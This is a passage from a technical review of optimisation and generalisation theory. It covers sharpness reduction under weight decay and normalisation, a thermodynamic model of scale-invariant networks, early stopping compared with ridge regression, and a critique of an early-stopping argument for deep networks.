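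Lyu and colleagues simulated this with 20 examples in 40 dimensions, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.0002$. After 1,000 steps, the training loss had fallen to about $10^{-14}$ and the test loss was 0.26. Over the next 39,000 steps, the test loss fell to 0.16 as the predictor approached the minimum-norm solution. Weight decay alone shrinks $w^\perp$ by a factor of about 50 in that time.

### Matrix completion and image classification

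In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues recovered a $50\times50$ matrix of rank 2 from 800 of its entries. They wrote the matrix as a product of two $50\times50$ factors, which imposes no limit on the rank, and applied batch normalisation to the output. The spherical sharpness began to drop at about step 2,000. The recovered matrix became nearly low-rank, and its mean squared error over all entries fell from 1.12 to 0.013. They leave why lower sharpness should favour low rank as an open question.

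They also trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and no data augmentation. They had made the network smooth and fully scale-invariant. It fitted every training image after about 680 steps, but its test accuracy kept rising for tens of thousands of steps as the spherical sharpness fell. Lyu and colleagues repeated the run without decay and without normalisation:

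| Run | Stage | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and decay | Training set first fitted | 69.1 |
| Normalisation and decay | After about 47,000 steps | 72.0 |
| Normalisation and decay | After a later loss spike | 84.3 |
| Normalisation, no decay | End of training | 66.4 |
| Decay, no normalisation | Training set first fitted | 56.8 |
| Decay, no normalisation | End of training | 56.3 |

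Both ingredients matter, but 12.3 of the 15.2 points gained after the network had fitted the data came once training had become unstable, and the theory describes only small oscillations near the minimisers. Lyu and colleagues say that large spikes do not always reduce the sharpness, and that it is still unexplained why they help generalisation. Even in the calmer phase, $\tilde\eta$ stayed above $2/\rho$ in a sample of 200 steps, whereas the theory predicts that it crosses back and forth.

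The experiments agreed better with the predicted dependence on $\eta\lambda$. On a subset of 2,000 images, the best test accuracy within 400,000 steps was 48.9% without decay, 51.1% with $\lambda = 0.00005$, 52.5% with 0.0001 and 55.1% with 0.0005. The sharpness fell more slowly when the decay was weaker, as the flow predicts. Runs with $\eta$ from $10^{-5}$ to 10, and $\lambda$ adjusted to keep $\eta\lambda$ the same, all ended with nearly the same sharpness, and their best accuracies lay between 52.7% and 54.6%.

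These results are for full-batch training. Lyu and colleagues expect that training with mini-batches may reduce a different measure of sharpness, which depends on the structure of the noise.

### What happens at a fixed length

The experiments of Kodryan and colleagues on a fixed sphere used mini-batches of 128 and no weight decay. Because the weights have a fixed length, the effective learning rate stays at the user's chosen $\tilde\eta$, and a run cannot settle at a minimum with sharpness $\rho > 2/\tilde\eta$, which is unstable. In their model function, the smallest possible sharpness is $2\sum_i\alpha_i$, so no stable minimum exists once $\tilde\eta$ exceeds $1/\sum_i\alpha_i$, which is the convergence threshold they proved.

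They trained a three-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18. They measured sharpness by the average size of the mini-batch gradient on the unit sphere, and checked that the largest Hessian eigenvalue showed the same pattern. Where training converged, higher effective learning rates led to flatter minima with lower test error, even at equal training loss. The minima lay in separate basins, with a barrier of high loss on the straight line between them. In the chaotic equilibrium at intermediate rates, the loss settled at a level that rose with the rate, and the weight vectors of all the layers rotated at about the same speed.

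Lowering the learning rate of a converging run kept it in the same basin. Raising the learning rate enough made the weights leave that basin and converge to a flatter one. We would expect this if a run can stay only in a basin where it is stable at its current learning rate.

In ordinary training with constant learning rates, ResNet-18 did best at the largest rate that still converged. But runs that start in the chaotic equilibrium and lower the rate later can do better. When the convolutional network was first trained on CIFAR-10 at an effective rate of 0.001, switching to any convergent rate led to minima as flat as the flattest reachable with a constant rate. When it was first trained at 0.01, the sharpness of the final minimum depended on the rate it switched to.

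Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, located the best starting rates more precisely, in a narrow band just above the convergence threshold. A scale-invariant ResNet-18 that started in this band and then switched to a small rate reached higher test accuracy than one trained at any constant rate low enough to converge, and the choice of small rate hardly mattered. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained this way, with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as good as with a standard schedule. Starting rates well above the band gave worse results when the rate was then dropped suddenly, but lowering it gradually made up for this.

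### The ideal-gas model

In the chaotic equilibrium the weights never settle, so the natural object to study is the distribution of their directions over a long run. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derived this distribution under a simplifying assumption. They supposed that the mini-batch noise on the unit sphere has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction perpendicular to the weights. The long-run density of the direction $u$ is then proportional to

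$$e^{-L(u)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\tilde\eta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A physical system with energy $L$ at temperature $T$ has a distribution of the same form, and the analogy extends to other quantities:

| Gas | Training |
|---|---|
| State of all the particles | Weight vector $w$ |
| Energy | Loss |
| Temperature $T$ | $\tilde\eta\sigma^2/2$ |
| Pressure $p$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ |
| Volume $V$ | $\lVert w\rVert^2/2$ |
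| Gas constant $R$ | $(d-1)/2$, for $d$ weights |

With these definitions, the equilibrium length of the weights satisfies the ideal gas law, $pV = RT$. Stronger weight decay shortens the weights, just as higher pressure compresses a gas.

The formula for the density also implies that flatter minima are more likely. If two basins have the same minimum loss, the wider one contains more directions with low loss. Each basin's probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_1h_2\cdots}$, where the $h_i$ are its curvatures, so doubling ten of them makes it 32 times less likely. This probability depends on all the curvatures, whereas the full-batch drift depends only on the largest.

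In a simulation with three weights and isotropic noise, the loss, the length and the entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread out, all closely followed the theory. In real networks the noise differs between directions, and an unknown function then replaces the loss as the energy. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues could therefore test only the length and a prediction about the entropy $S$,

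$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

For a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, the largest error in this equation was 3.0% on CIFAR-10 and 5.6% on CIFAR-100. For a convolutional network, the largest error was 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and 23.3% on CIFAR-100, and the average errors were 6.1% and 12.3%. They attribute the poorer fit partly to noisy entropy estimates near the ends of the range of settings.

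However, we can derive the same equation without thermodynamics. By the scaling law for decay, multiplying $\eta$ by $c^2$ and dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$ makes the weights $c$ times longer and leaves the distribution of their directions unchanged, provided the distribution of the weights no longer depends on their initial values. The entropy then changes only through the length, by $(d-1)\log c$, so the equation holds for any energy function. A good fit is evidence that the initial values no longer matter, but not that the network drifts towards flatter minima.

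The other predictions held with some exceptions. The measured weight length matched the prediction well except at large $\eta$ and $\lambda$, where the continuous-time theory underestimates it because it omits the growth caused by the full-batch gradient. The noise variance changed with $\eta\lambda$, although the model assumes it is constant. In a more ordinary ResNet-18, where 1,600 of 176,152 parameters were not scale-invariant, the weights were systematically longer than predicted, and the error in the entropy equation reached 8.6%.

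The model fails for networks that can fit all their training data. A wider ResNet-18 reached a stationary state only at the highest effective learning rates. At lower rates its loss and gradient noise kept falling, so the temperature went to zero and there was no stationary distribution. But this is the case in which many solutions fit the data and training determines which one the network reaches.

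### Does lower sharpness cause better generalisation?

The drift towards lower spherical sharpness has been proved for small $\eta\lambda$, and experiments show it well beyond the proof's assumptions. These results don't establish whether the drift causes the better test accuracy.

The strongest general evidence that flatter minima generalise better comes from two studies that Lyu and colleagues cite. Jiang and colleagues compared many measures that might predict generalisation, and concluded that those based on sharpness did best overall. Foret and colleagues designed a training method, SAM, that improves generalisation by minimising sharpness directly. This is closer to a causal test because it changes sharpness instead of only measuring it. Lyu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the test error that includes spherical sharpness as an added term, so a flatter minimum lowers the bound.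 However, a sharp minimum can still have a low test error.

Some of the strongest counter-evidence comes from the fixed-length experiments. Kodryan and colleagues took networks that had trained at the highest learning rates of the chaotic equilibrium and continued training them at different convergent rates. The resulting minima covered almost the whole range of sharpness seen with constant rates, but a much narrower range of test errors. If sharpness determined test error, the two ranges should have matched. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues also found that the link between sharpness and test error was more complex in networks trained this way than in those trained at a constant convergent rate, which they describe as consistent with recent work, including a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. In a small transformer that Kodryan and colleagues trained to classify news articles,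 the lowest test errors occurred both at rates that converged and at rates that did not.

The learning rate could explain why sharpness and test error often move together, because it limits how sharp a stable minimum can be and also affects which features of the data a network learns. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues built an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient to classify every example. The network relied on all of them about equally and generalised poorly at small learning rates, but specialised in a few at the best rates. On CIFAR-10, the best starting rates made ResNet-18 rely more on patterns of medium spatial frequency, which earlier studies had linked to good generalisation. In experiments that vary only the learning rate, we can't separate the effect of the features learned from that of sharpness.

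Regression shows that flatness cannot help on every problem, because lower spherical sharpness there means only a shorter predictor. If the true coefficients in the three-coordinate example are $(1, 1, 0)$, the drift removes an error. If they are $(1, 1, 1.41)$, a run that starts with the right predictor drifts away from it, and its test error rises while its training error stays close to zero.

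## Why does early stopping regularise overparameterised linear models?

The effect of early stopping is easiest to see in linear models without normalisation. For least squares, we can calculate it exactly and compare it with ridge regression.

### How far descent has fitted each direction

Take $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$. Let $s$ be an eigenvalue of the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, so that $s$ is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot. Write $c_t$ for the component of the weights along the matching eigenvector after $t$ steps, and $\hat c$ for the value of that component that fits the data best. As we saw, each step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error multiplies the error $c_t - \hat c$ by $1-\eta s$. Starting from $c_0 = 0$, this gives

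$$c_t = \big(1 - (1-\eta s)^t\big)\,\hat c .$$

The factor in front of $\hat c$ is the fraction of this component that gradient descent has fitted so far. If $\eta s$ is below 1, this fraction rises steadily from 0 towards 1, and faster for larger $s$. In directions with $s = 0$ the weights stay at zero, so gradient descent eventually converges to the minimum-norm solution.

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$. It also multiplies each $\hat c$ by a fraction, which is $s/(s+\lambda)$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, matched the two methods by setting $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. With small steps, $1-(1-\eta s)^t$ is approximately $1 - e^{-\eta ts}$, so only the product $\eta t$ matters. At $\eta t = 10$ the fractions are:

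| Eigenvalue $s$ | Fraction fitted by descent | Fraction fitted by ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

In weak directions, gradient descent and ridge regression both fit a fraction close to $\eta ts$ of the component. In strong directions, gradient descent leaves a fraction $e^{-\eta ts}$ unfitted, while ridge leaves about $1/(\eta ts)$.

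No single $\lambda$ makes the two columns equal, but a penalty that varies with direction does. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow stopped at time $\eta t$ gives exactly the solution of a penalised least-squares problem, in which the squared component along each eigenvector has the penalty coefficient

$$\frac{s}{e^{\eta ts} - 1}.$$

At $\eta t = 10$ the penalty is 0.00005, 0.058 and 0.095 for the three eigenvalues in the table, whereas ridge uses 0.1 for all of them. So for least squares started at zero, stopping early is equivalent to regularisation with a penalty that is close to ridge's in directions with small eigenvalues and almost zero in directions with large ones. A similar result has been proved for finite steps. Applied mathematicians were already using early-stopped descent in the 1970s to solve equations whose solutions are very sensitive to noise.

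### Bias, variance and the best stopping time

A penalty improves predictions only if the best fit to the training data is unreliable. Suppose the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $b$ be the true component along the eigenvector. The fitted value $\hat c$ is then $b$ plus an error of variance $\sigma^2/(ns)$. If training has fitted a fraction $g$ of $\hat c$, the expected squared error in this component is

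$$(1-g)^2b^2 + g^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{ns}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the signal that gradient descent has not yet fitted. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise that gradient descent has fitted. As training continues, $g$ rises, so the bias falls and the variance grows.

The noise is worst where $s$ is small, because the data contain little information about those directions. Gradient descent fits those directions last, so at an intermediate time it has fitted most of the reliable components and little of the unreliable ones.

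For example, take the three eigenvalues in the table, let every true component equal 1, and let $\sigma^2/n = 0.02$. The squared error, summed over the three components, starts at 3 and then changes as follows:

| $\eta t$ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| No stopping | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

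The total is lowest near $\eta t = 40$. Without noise, the variance column would be zero and there would be no reason to stop early.

### How long to train as the data grow

More data reduce the noise, so the best stopping time gets later. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) works out how much later for kernel methods, which are linear models in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. It compares two runs of gradient descent that start at zero, a real one on the $m$ training examples and an imaginary one on the true distribution of the data. Because the imaginary run uses the true distribution, it converges to the best possible predictor. The real run usually converges to a function that overfits. The gap between the runs is the variance, and the distance from the imaginary run to the best possible predictor is the bias.

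Their stopping time balances bounds on these two quantities. With a constant step size, it is of order $m^{1/(2r+2)}$, and the error of the stopped predictor is at most of order $m^{-r/(2r+2)}$. Here $r$ measures how concentrated the target is in directions with large eigenvalues. With $r = 1$, sixteen times as much data doubles the stopping time and halves the bound on the error.

Yao and colleagues describe their rates as suboptimal, since lower bounds suggest that $m^{-r/(2r+1)}$ is the best achievable. The constant in front of their rate also grows exponentially with $r$. But they point out that the rate approaches $m^{-1/2}$ as $r$ increases, whereas the bounds then available for ridge regression never improved beyond $m^{-1/3}$. This limit, known as saturation, arises because ridge shrinks even the strongest directions noticeably. Fitting them better requires a smaller $\lambda$, which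 increases the noise in the other directions.

The stopping time of Yao and colleagues depends on $r$, which the user doesn't know. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) proposed a stopping rule for kernel regression that uses only the training data. They proved that it reaches the best possible worst-case rates for several classes of functions. In simulations it compared favourably with a rule based on held-out data.

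### Is tuned stopping as good as tuned ridge regression?

The two fractions are close enough to limit how much the two methods' errors can differ. With $x = \eta ts$, the unfitted part under descent, $e^{-x}$, is never more than ridge's, $1/(1+x)$, so descent's bias is never larger. The fitted part, $1 - e^{-x}$, is never more than 1.2985 times ridge's, so the variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. Ali and colleagues concluded that gradient flow has at most 1.69 times the expected squared error of ridge at every stopping time. This holds for any inputs and any true weights, as long as the targets follow the linear model with uncorrelated noise of equal variance.

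That result applies to the error in the weights and in the predictions for the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the same bound only on average over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. Under the same assumption, they showed that when both methods are tuned optimally, the error of descent is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the lowest error of descent was 1.0036 times that of ridge.

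Ridge comes out ahead in this comparison because the assumption favours it. The squared error in one component is lowest when the fitted fraction is

$$g = \frac{s}{s+\lambda^*}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{nb^2}.$$

If $b^2$ is the same in every direction, ridge with $\lambda = \lambda^*$ gives the best fraction in all of them at once, but gradient descent would need a different stopping time for each. In the three-component example, those times are $\eta t = 3.9$, 17.9 and 40.5. The best single stopping time gives a total error of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for ridge with $\lambda = 0.02$.

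Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, proved this for predictions on new inputs. They assume that the true weights are random and have the same expected square in every direction. If the training inputs have at least two different non-zero eigenvalues and new inputs vary in every direction, gradient descent without a penalty has a higher error than the best ridge predictor at every stopping time.

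They also studied gradient descent on the ridge objective itself. With the best $\lambda$ and a small enough step size, the error falls at every step and tends to that of the best ridge predictor. The fraction fitted in each direction rises towards its best value and never passes it, whereas without a penalty it continues to 1. With the right penalty, therefore, the only reason to stop early is to save computation.

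Stark and Steinberger conclude that explicit regularisation can bring the error as close as we like to the best achievable, and that early stopping cannot. To make this practical, they estimate the best $\lambda$ from the data with less computation than cross-validation. But the bound of Ali and colleagues applies under the same assumption, so the error of tuned early stopping is at most 22% higher, and the gap can be far smaller. The result can also fail if the true weights line up with the direction in which the inputs vary most.

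In that case, early stopping can give a much lower error than ridge regression. Suppose that the true weights in the three-component example are $(10, 0, 0)$, so the whole signal is in the strongest direction. Gradient descent fits that direction almost completely by $\eta t = 5$, while the other two are still mostly unfitted, and the total error is 0.06. With the best ridge penalty, about 0.034, the total error is 0.34. This is the saturation that Yao and colleagues described.

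In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that, in any linear regression problem that meets their conditions, gradient descent with a stopping time inversely proportional to $\lambda$ has a prediction error at most a constant factor times ridge's. Unlike the result of Ali and colleagues for new inputs, this bound holds for every choice of true weights, but it requires the inputs to have independent, light-tailed coordinates once we rescale them to have equal variance. In some problems, even the best ridge penalty gives an error larger than that of early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size.

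Wu and colleagues constructed problems where full-batch gradient descent, even with the best stopping time, does much worse than stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. But when the eigenvalues shrink quickly and without sudden drops, full-batch descent is never worse by more than a constant factor.

### Other convex losses

For the logistic loss the curvature changes as the weights move, so there is no formula for the fraction fitted in each direction. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, used a more general tool. Let $L$ be any convex loss whose curvature is at most $M$, and run descent from zero with $\eta \le 1/M$. Then for every vector $z$,

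$$L(w_t) - L(z) \le \frac{1}{2\eta t}\Big(\|z\|^2 - \|w_t - z\|^2\Big).$$

Because the loss is convex and the step size is limited, each step reduces the squared distance between the weights and $z$ by at least $2\eta$ times the amount by which the new loss exceeds $L(z)$. The loss never rises, so each of the $t$ steps reduces the squared distance by at least $2\eta(L(w_t) - L(z))$. Adding up these reductions proves the inequality.

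The right-hand side is at most $\|z\|^2/(2\eta t)$. The loss of the stopped weights is therefore never much higher than that of any short vector $z$. With $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, Paik and colleagues derived

$$\min_z\Big(L(z) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\|z\|^2\Big) \le L(w_t) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\|w_t\|^2 \le \min_z\Big(L(z) + \lambda\|z\|^2\Big).$$

The stopped weights nearly minimise a ridge objective, in the sense that the objective's value at these weights lies between its minimum values for two penalties that differ by a factor of four. For a single least-squares component with $s = 0.1$, $\hat c = 1$ and $\eta t = 10$, the value at the stopped weight is 0.0168, much closer to the lower bound of 0.0167 than to the upper bound of 0.0333.

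Paik and colleagues also used the inequality to bound prediction errors in models such as linear and logistic regression. Their bounds for stopped descent shrink at the same rate as their bounds for ridge. The errors themselves could still differ, since these are only upper bounds, and Paik and colleagues call their inequalities "somewhat coarse". In their experiments, though, the two methods gave similar solutions and prediction errors, both with fewer weights than examples and with more.

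The same inequality shows how far apart the two solutions can be. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared $w_t$ with the vector $u$ that minimises $L(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2$, again with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. Since $u$ is the minimum of an objective that curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction,

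$$L(w_t) - L(u) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\|u\|^2 - \|w_t\|^2 + \|w_t - u\|^2\Big).$$

Combining this with the previous inequality at $z = u$ gives

$$\|w_t - u\| \le \frac{\|w_t\|}{\sqrt2}.$$

The angle between $w_t$ and $u$ is therefore at most 45°, and $w_t$ is between about 0.59 and 3.41 times as long as $u$. These bounds hold at every stopping time, but they are weak, since classifiers whose weights are 45° apart can make quite different predictions.

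The directions agree much better late in training. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) compares descent with the vectors that minimise the loss among those of length at most $B$, for linear classifiers whose loss keeps falling as the weights grow, as the logistic loss does on separable data. If the direction of the descent weights converges as $t$ grows, or the direction of the constrained minimiser converges as $B$ grows, then both converge to the same limit. The step size must be small, but the loss can be any convex function that decreases strictly to zero.

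The limiting direction depends on how the loss behaves for large outputs. With an exponential tail, it is the maximum-margin direction. With a loss that falls as a power of the output, its margin can be much smaller. For the loss $1/z$, where $z$ is the label times the output, Ji and colleagues constructed datasets of $n$ examples on which the maximum margin stays constant as $n$ grows, but the margin in the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They also constructed a loss that alternates between the two kinds of tail, so that the direction of the constrained minimiser never converges.

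Even when the directions of the two solutions converge, the distance between their weights can grow. Wu and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression on separable data, this distance tends to zero if the support vectors span the same space as all the data. They also found a two-point dataset on which it grows without limit, though possibly only as slowly as $\log\log\|w_t\|$.

Ji and colleagues note that their theorem applies only to fairly late stopping, where the matching penalty is very weak. They leave open what happens when training stops much sooner, where we expect regularisation to matter most.

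### Logistic regression with noisy labels

Wu and colleagues answered part of that question for classification with noisy labels. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and that the probability of a positive label is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^\top w^*}}$$

for some true weight vector $w^*$. Even a classifier that knew $w^*$ would make mistakes on new data. But if the inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are examples, some weight vector classifies the whole training set correctly, including the examples whose labels are wrong by chance.

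With a well-chosen stopping time, the expected logistic loss on new data approaches its lowest possible value as the sample grows. This holds for every problem of this kind in which the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ have a finite sum and $x^\top w^*$ has finite variance, even with infinitely many weights. The stopped model is also calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and its error rate approaches the lowest possible.

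When $w^*$ has finite length, training can stop at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of $w^*$. One step earlier, the loss is still higher than that of $w^*$, so the inequality above, with $z = w^*$, implies that $\|w_{t-1} - w^*\| \le \|w^*\|$. Just before training stops, the weights are therefore at most twice as long as $w^*$. They also fit the training data about as well as $w^*$ does, and these two facts together let us bound the error on new data.

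Without early stopping, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1. If an input's true probability of a positive label is 0.8, a model that predicts a probability near 1 has a squared calibration error of about 0.04 there, and its loss is very large the one time in five that the label is negative. Wu and colleagues proved that, as training continues, the expected logistic loss on new data tends to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

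Both failures come from the length of the weights, so shortening the weights after training could repair some of the damage. The error rate depends only on their direction, and Wu and colleagues showed that this can be poor too. They proved a lower bound for every classifier that fits all the training labels, under these assumptions:

- Only a limited number $k$ of directions carry any signal, and $n$ is somewhat larger than $k\log k$.
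- The variance of $x^\top w^*$ lies between two positive constants, so the labels stay noisy.
- The number of directions in which the inputs vary is of order $n\log n$.

With high probability, the error rate of any such classifier then exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving this bound requires raising $n$ to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to $10^{12}$. Under weak conditions, such as a fixed $k$, the number of examples that early-stopped gradient descent needs grows only as a power of the desired accuracy.

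The lower bound covers only problems in which the number of directions grows with the sample in this way. In other settings, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, maximum-margin classifiers predict well despite noisy labels. The stopping times in their theorems also depend on $w^*$, which is unknown in practice. The theorems therefore show what the best stopping time can achieve, but they don't show what a rule based on validation data would find.

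*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) gives a stronger result for a different kind of data. The two classes are Gaussian with opposite means, and a fixed fraction of the labels is flipped at random. Because of the flips, a logistic model cannot match the true class probabilities, although the best classifier is still linear. The paper proves that when the eigenvalues of the covariance shrink quickly and smoothly, no method has a better worst-case rate than gradient descent stopped at a suitable time.

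If the $i$-th eigenvalue falls as $i^{-2}$, for example, the excess error rate shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. This error shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ for classifiers that fit every label, when the number of weights is of order $n\log n$. The lower bound holds even if the signal is spread over many directions. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 weights and a tenth of the labels flipped, the excess error first fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit.

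Buna and colleagues analyse stopping gradient descent at the first step where the weight vector is at least four times as long as $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the weight vector of the best classifier, where $\mu$ is the centre of the positive class. Stopping works here by limiting the length of the weight vector, as a ridge penalty does.

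## Can early stopping be derived from the dynamics of normalised weights?

For linear models, early stopping acts much like a penalty on the norm of the weights. In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) tried to extend this equivalence to deep networks by following the weights of each layer under a constraint on their norm. They write in the main text that an appendix shows the equivalence, but the appendix contains only "a possible approach to prove" it.

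The derivation of early stopping does not work as it stands. The constraint doesn't single out a stopping time, and the theorem the derivation relies on preserves neither norms nor margins. A simpler version gives an exact result when the weights can move in only one direction, and an approximate result in some other cases.

### The multiplier system

In a ReLU network without bias terms, we can write the weight matrix of layer $k$ as $W_k = \rho_kV_k$ with $\|V_k\| = 1$. The network is homogeneous in each layer's weights, so its output is $\rho = \rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_K$ times the output of the normalised network, which has weights $V_k$. Let $f_n$ be the label of example $n$ times the normalised network's output on that example, so that $f_n$ is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The exponential loss is then $\sum_n e^{-\rho f_n}$.

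To hold each $V_k$ at unit norm, Poggio and colleagues add a term with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$, a number whose role is to enforce a constraint:

$$L = \sum_n e^{-\rho f_n} + \sum_k \lambda_k\big(\|V_k\|^2 - 1\big).$$

They then run gradient flow on $\rho_k$ and $V_k$ separately:

$$\dot\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho_k}\sum_n f_n e^{-\rho f_n}, \qquad \dot V_k = \rho\sum_n e^{-\rho f_n}\,\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial V_k} - 2\lambda_kV_k .$$

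Now follow the squared norm $z = \|V_k\|^2$ of one layer. Its rate of change is twice the inner product of $V_k$ and $\dot V_k$. By homogeneity, the inner product of $V_k$ and $\partial f_n/\partial V_k$ is $f_n$, so

$$\dot z = 2\big(C(t) - 2\lambda z\big), \qquad C(t) = \rho\sum_n f_n e^{-\rho f_n}.$$

Poggio and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 and write $\dot z = C(t) - 2\lambda z$. This changes how fast $z$ moves but not its equilibrium value.

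Once the network classifies every example correctly and $\rho$ is large, $C$ falls towards zero. At unit norm, $z$ stops changing when $C = 2\lambda$. Poggio and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ determines a finite time $T_0$ at which $C(T_0) = 2\lambda(T_0)$. They add that the dynamics near $V_k(T_0)$ are topologically the same with this $\lambda$ as with $\lambda = 0$. Stopping an unpenalised run at $T_0$ would then be equivalent to training with a small penalty.

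### Does the multiplier fix a stopping time?

Suppose first that $\lambda$ is constant and $C$ is decreasing. If $z$ starts at 1 with $C$ above $2\lambda$, it rises, peaks above 1 when $C = 2\lambda z$, and then falls. It cannot level off later, because $C$ keeps decreasing. So $z$ passes through 1 and keeps falling towards zero.

Even if $z$ equals 1 at exactly the moment when $C = 2\lambda$, it does not stay there. Take a one-layer model with a single training example of margin 1. While the constraint holds, $\dot\rho = e^{-\rho}$, and starting from $\rho = 0$ gives

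$$\rho(t) = \log(1+t).$$

At $t = 1{,}000$, $\rho$ is 6.91 and $C$ is 0.0069, so the multiplier is $\lambda = 0.00345$. If we hold $\lambda$ at this value from then on, $z$ starts at 1 with $\dot z = 0$, but $\rho$ is still growing, so $C$ falls and $z$ follows. Numerical integration gives $z$ of about 0.84 at $t = 2{,}000$ and 0.48 at $t = 10{,}000$. In the long run $V$ shrinks to zero while $\rho$ grows to compensate, because this lowers the added term without raising the loss. An L2 penalty on scale-invariant weights fails to limit complexity for the same reason.

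Alternatively, the multiplier can follow $C(t)/2$ throughout training. Then $\dot z$ is proportional to $C(1 - z)$, and $z$ stays at 1. But $C(T) = 2\lambda(T)$ then holds at every time $T$, so every moment of training qualifies as $T_0$. Choosing a value of $\lambda$ picks out a time only because $\lambda$ decreases during training, and the dynamics do not stop at that time.

The weights also keep changing direction. Poggio and colleagues set $\lambda_k$ by requiring $\dot V_k = 0$, but this gives a separate equation for each weight in the layer, and a single number generally cannot satisfy them all. $\lambda_k$ can cancel only the part of the gradient that lies along $V_k$. The perpendicular part still turns $V_k$, and in the one-layer case this gives the flow of weight normalisation.

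A more basic problem is that the multiplier acts on $V_k$, whose norm the constraint already fixes, and not on $\rho$, which grows during training. The equation for $\dot\rho_k$ does not contain $\lambda$. At unit norm, the added term is zero for any $\lambda$, so it does not penalise one solution more than another. To imitate early stopping, a penalty has to act on $\rho$.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem preserves

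The last step of the 2018 argument uses the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which concerns a smooth flow near an equilibrium, a point where the flow is at rest. Near that point, a linear system approximates the flow. If none of the linear system's eigenvalues has zero real part, the equilibrium is called hyperbolic, and the theorem guarantees a continuous map, with a continuous inverse, that carries the nearby trajectories onto those of the linear system. Two flows related in this way are called topologically conjugate.

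In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a deep network inherits the minimum-norm property of a linear model. In the paper's early-stopping argument, they also use it to equate the flow at $\lambda(T_0)$ with the flow at $\lambda = 0$.

Conjugacy is too weak for the first purpose. They point out that two hyperbolic linear flows are conjugate whenever the signs of their eigenvalues match. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both shrink at rate 1 in one flow, while in another $x_1$ shrinks at rate 1 and $x_2$ at rate 3. The map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1, x_2^3)$ carries every trajectory of the first flow onto a trajectory of the second.

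The point $(0.8, 0)$ is closer to the origin than $(0.6, 0.6)$. The map leaves $(0.8, 0)$ fixed but sends $(0.6, 0.6)$ to $(0.6, 0.216)$, which is closer to the origin than $(0.8, 0)$. Since conjugacy can reverse the order of two lengths, it need not map a minimum-norm solution to a minimum-norm solution. It does not preserve margins either, because they also depend on length.

The mathematical literature contains similar warnings. *Higher regularity of homeomorphisms in the Hartman-Grobman theorem for semilinear evolution equations* (2022) notes that a linearisation that is only continuous may fail to distinguish a node from a focus, where trajectories spiral inwards. Gradient flows have no spirals, but the example shows how much the linearising map can distort. According to *Linearization and Hölder Continuity for Nonautonomous Systems* (2020), the map is generally only locally Hölder continuous,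 which allows it to stretch very small distances by an unlimited factor. The same is generally true of the maps in Palmer's version of the theorem, which applies to equations that change with time.

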